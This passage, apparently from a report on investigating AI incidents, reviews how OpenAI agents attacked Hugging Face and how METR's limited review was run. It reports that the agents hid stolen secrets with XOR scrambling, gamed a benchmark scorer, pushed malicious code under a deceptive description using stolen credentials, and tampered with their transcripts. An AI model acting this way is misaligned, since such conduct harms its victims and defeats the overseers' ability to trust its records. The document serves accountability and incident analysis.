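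The scrambling used an operation called XOR, which combines each character's binary code with a key. For example, one simple key turns "hf_" into "BLu", which any search for tokens would miss. Applying the same key again reverses the scrambling, so anyone who has the key can recover the original text once they have found all the pieces and put them in order.

Once Hugging Face had reproduced the key, it recovered four times as many secrets as its first search had found. A company that replaced only the first set would have left about three quarters of the recovered secrets usable by an intruder. Even with the key, Hugging Face said it had deciphered most of the hidden data, not all of it. It is therefore safer to replace every credential that a compromised machine could read, whether or not it appears in the logs.

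### When commercial models refused to help

The logs contained 17,600 actions, too many to read by hand, so Hugging Face gave them to AI models. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The refusals are understandable, because an attacker could easily claim to be an incident responder and might want the same explanation of how an exploit works. A provider cannot tell the two apart from the text of a request, so it has to verify the requesting organisation in advance.

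Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran a compressed version on its own machines, so no provider could block its requests, and used it to work out the scrambling, decode the hidden files and build a tool for browsing the record. Keeping the evidence in-house also meant that Hugging Face could not unknowingly send it to the company whose model had attacked it. Hugging Face could not have known about this advantage at the time, but any victim that doesn't know whose model attacked it might otherwise make that mistake.

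Investigators still have to check a local model's conclusions against the logs. A small company may not have the hardware to run a large model, but it could arrange for a security firm to run one. It should test that arrangement on an old incident before a new one occurs.

Providers have since made exceptions for particular investigators. METR also ran into safeguards when it used GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's offices to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI then switched off the cybersecurity filters for the team and supplied a less restricted version, which METR called crucial. OpenAI had also promised Hugging Face special access for cyber defence. These arrangements followed a famous incident and involved organisations that OpenAI already knew. An ordinary freight company such as Quay would need a standing scheme that could approve it within an hour or two.

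### Testing competing explanations

The disagreement over the agents' goal shows how a joint investigation can test explanations. Hugging Face and OpenAI first thought the agents were only trying to get the benchmark's solutions, in which case the agents should have stopped looking once they had them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which would have given them a reason to continue.

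The agents needed to submit a "flag", a piece of text that proves a successful break-in. METR found that within four hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not stop there, because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

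HiddenLayer's files also fit METR's explanation. Five of them come from an earlier AI agent's security test, including the agent's session record and feedback from an automated checker. These would help an agent trying to learn how a scorer judges a run. HiddenLayer read them more generally as evidence of cheating, and said it didn't have the evidence to answer questions about motive.

The first explanation was partly right. The agents reached five datasets connected with the benchmark, and METR found that some agents joined the attack to look for solutions to particular tasks. The hundreds of agents may have had more than one motive, but the evidence supports METR's view of the main one.

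Investigators should list the questions they could not answer, with the record that might answer each one. METR does this well, stating for example that a few of the agents involved may be missing from its data. For Larch and Quay, the list would start with the login at 11:05, which the address's internet provider might be able to trace.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Three people carried out the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they published on 26 August.

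The extra visits changed the result. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method tends to miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not the first phase of a project.

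To check how complete the larger set was, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If it had traced all 100, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 3% came from other agents. Any joint investigation could use this method by sampling entries from the victim's logs and looking for them in the operator's transcripts.

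The terms limited the review in several ways:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later.
- The team agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the company's response were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had over 100.
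- The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI did not pay for the work but supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing.

The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

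GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in about 5% of the attack activity. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. Future investigators could give a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's model and read the cases where the two models' findings differ.

### Do such terms defeat independence?

Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site, quickly criticised *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that OpenAI's power to redact meant the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", and pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Another thought the team was far too small and its scope too narrow, and warned that using the same model to investigate itself would fail completely if the models were conspiring.

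METR acknowledges part of this. It wrote that it was aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, and it shows that METR was under real pressure even if OpenAI never made a threat.

The free computing matters less than the access to OpenAI's transcripts, which METR could not have bought. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it could have paid the $400,000 itself.

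Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, also took up the criticism. On 9 September he asked OpenAI why it had supplied data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests. He wrote that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who runs it, but if the posts are genuine, they show that a review confined to a few weeks and one main message board can miss relevant activity.

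Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a separate inquiry by Senator Josh Hawley, who complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". He was referring to OpenAI's own report, so METR's assurance about redactions in the METR report does not address his complaint.

A company can also use an independent review as a reason to withhold its records. Casar, a member of Congress, asked OpenAI for its logs. On 31 August, the company referred him to its own publications and the METR review, and he called this reply insufficient. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish raw logs, which contain other people's credentials. But METR could not inspect everything Casar wanted to know about, so its report is a poor substitute for the logs.

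The critics are right about the terms but overstate their case against the findings. METR contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the motive, reported that agents had tampered with their transcripts and detailed its own weaknesses. The report would probably have looked different if OpenAI had fully controlled it. It is good evidence about how the agents behaved in the week of the attack, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI managed the incident well, because METR did not investigate that.

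### METR's agreement with Anthropic

As announced, METR's later agreement with Anthropic looks better. Anthropic said on 9 September that METR would investigate the company's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two could extend. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

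Anthropic's staff found the transcripts containing the fourth incident while preparing data for METR, so the agreement was useful before the investigation began. Preparing records for an outsider gives a company a reason to check whether its own search missed anything.

METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. If the eight weeks started with the announcement, they ended on 4 November, but METR's list of publications on 23 November had no report on the Claude incidents. METR and Anthropic may have extended the work, which would be reasonable for seven long runs and a large archive. Until METR publishes, outsiders cannot assess the promise of wider access. Anthropic could help by saying when it expects the report and what material it may remove.

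METR has also had more time at OpenAI since August. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome results about a company whose cooperation it needs.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR published its own proposals on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them, companies should log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst. These should establish what the agents did and why, and then trace the behaviour back to its causes in training. METR's review at OpenAI fell well short of this:

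| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or working test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for the same behaviour | Out of scope |
| Find out whether the agents would do something worse | Out of scope |
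| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

METR would also like to retrain models without parts of the training data, to see which parts produced the behaviour. That would be the most direct test of the cause, but it could be very expensive for a large model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts.

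Air-accident investigation works in similar stages. Under international rules, investigators normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year, though many investigations take longer. METR published its report 28 days after agreeing terms with OpenAI. The report makes sense as a preliminary one, and some of the criticism would be much weaker if a full investigation had followed.

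The larger difference is who controls the investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides what to investigate in an air accident, can compel people to hand over evidence and writes the findings itself. The airline and the manufacturer take part because they understand the aircraft, but they cannot remove a conclusion they dislike. In 2024 the board ended Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed an open inquiry with reporters. METR had none of these powers, and OpenAI could have ended the arrangement at any time.

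Air-accident investigators also aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, and American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could make AI developers more candid. But Hugging Face or a customer may have a fair claim for compensation, so the rule should protect the investigators' conclusions and leave the logs available to a court.

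A plane crash is hard to hide, and aircraft carry recorders that meet a common standard. By contrast, an AI developer may be the only one that knows an incident happened, and it chooses what to record. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would therefore need rules that require developers to report incidents and specify which logs they must keep. Blumenthal says his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits mandatory.

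Until a law exists, a developer could offer better terms voluntarily:

- The investigators choose the period and the transcripts, and publish a list of any requests the company refused.
- They can run every model involved, on a sealed machine if necessary.
- The company may remove security details, trade secrets and other people's data, and the report marks each removal.
- The company's objections to the findings go in an appendix.
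- The report comes out on a date fixed in advance, even if some questions are still open.

Aviation also investigates near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry cover them as well as accidents, which lets investigators find patterns across many cases. METR made a start on this for AI agents in May 2026 with a report on 44 incidents in which developers' agents had acted against their users' intentions. A rule covering near misses would have applied to the port sweep of 27 June. An investigator could then have asked, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, why the test was still running.
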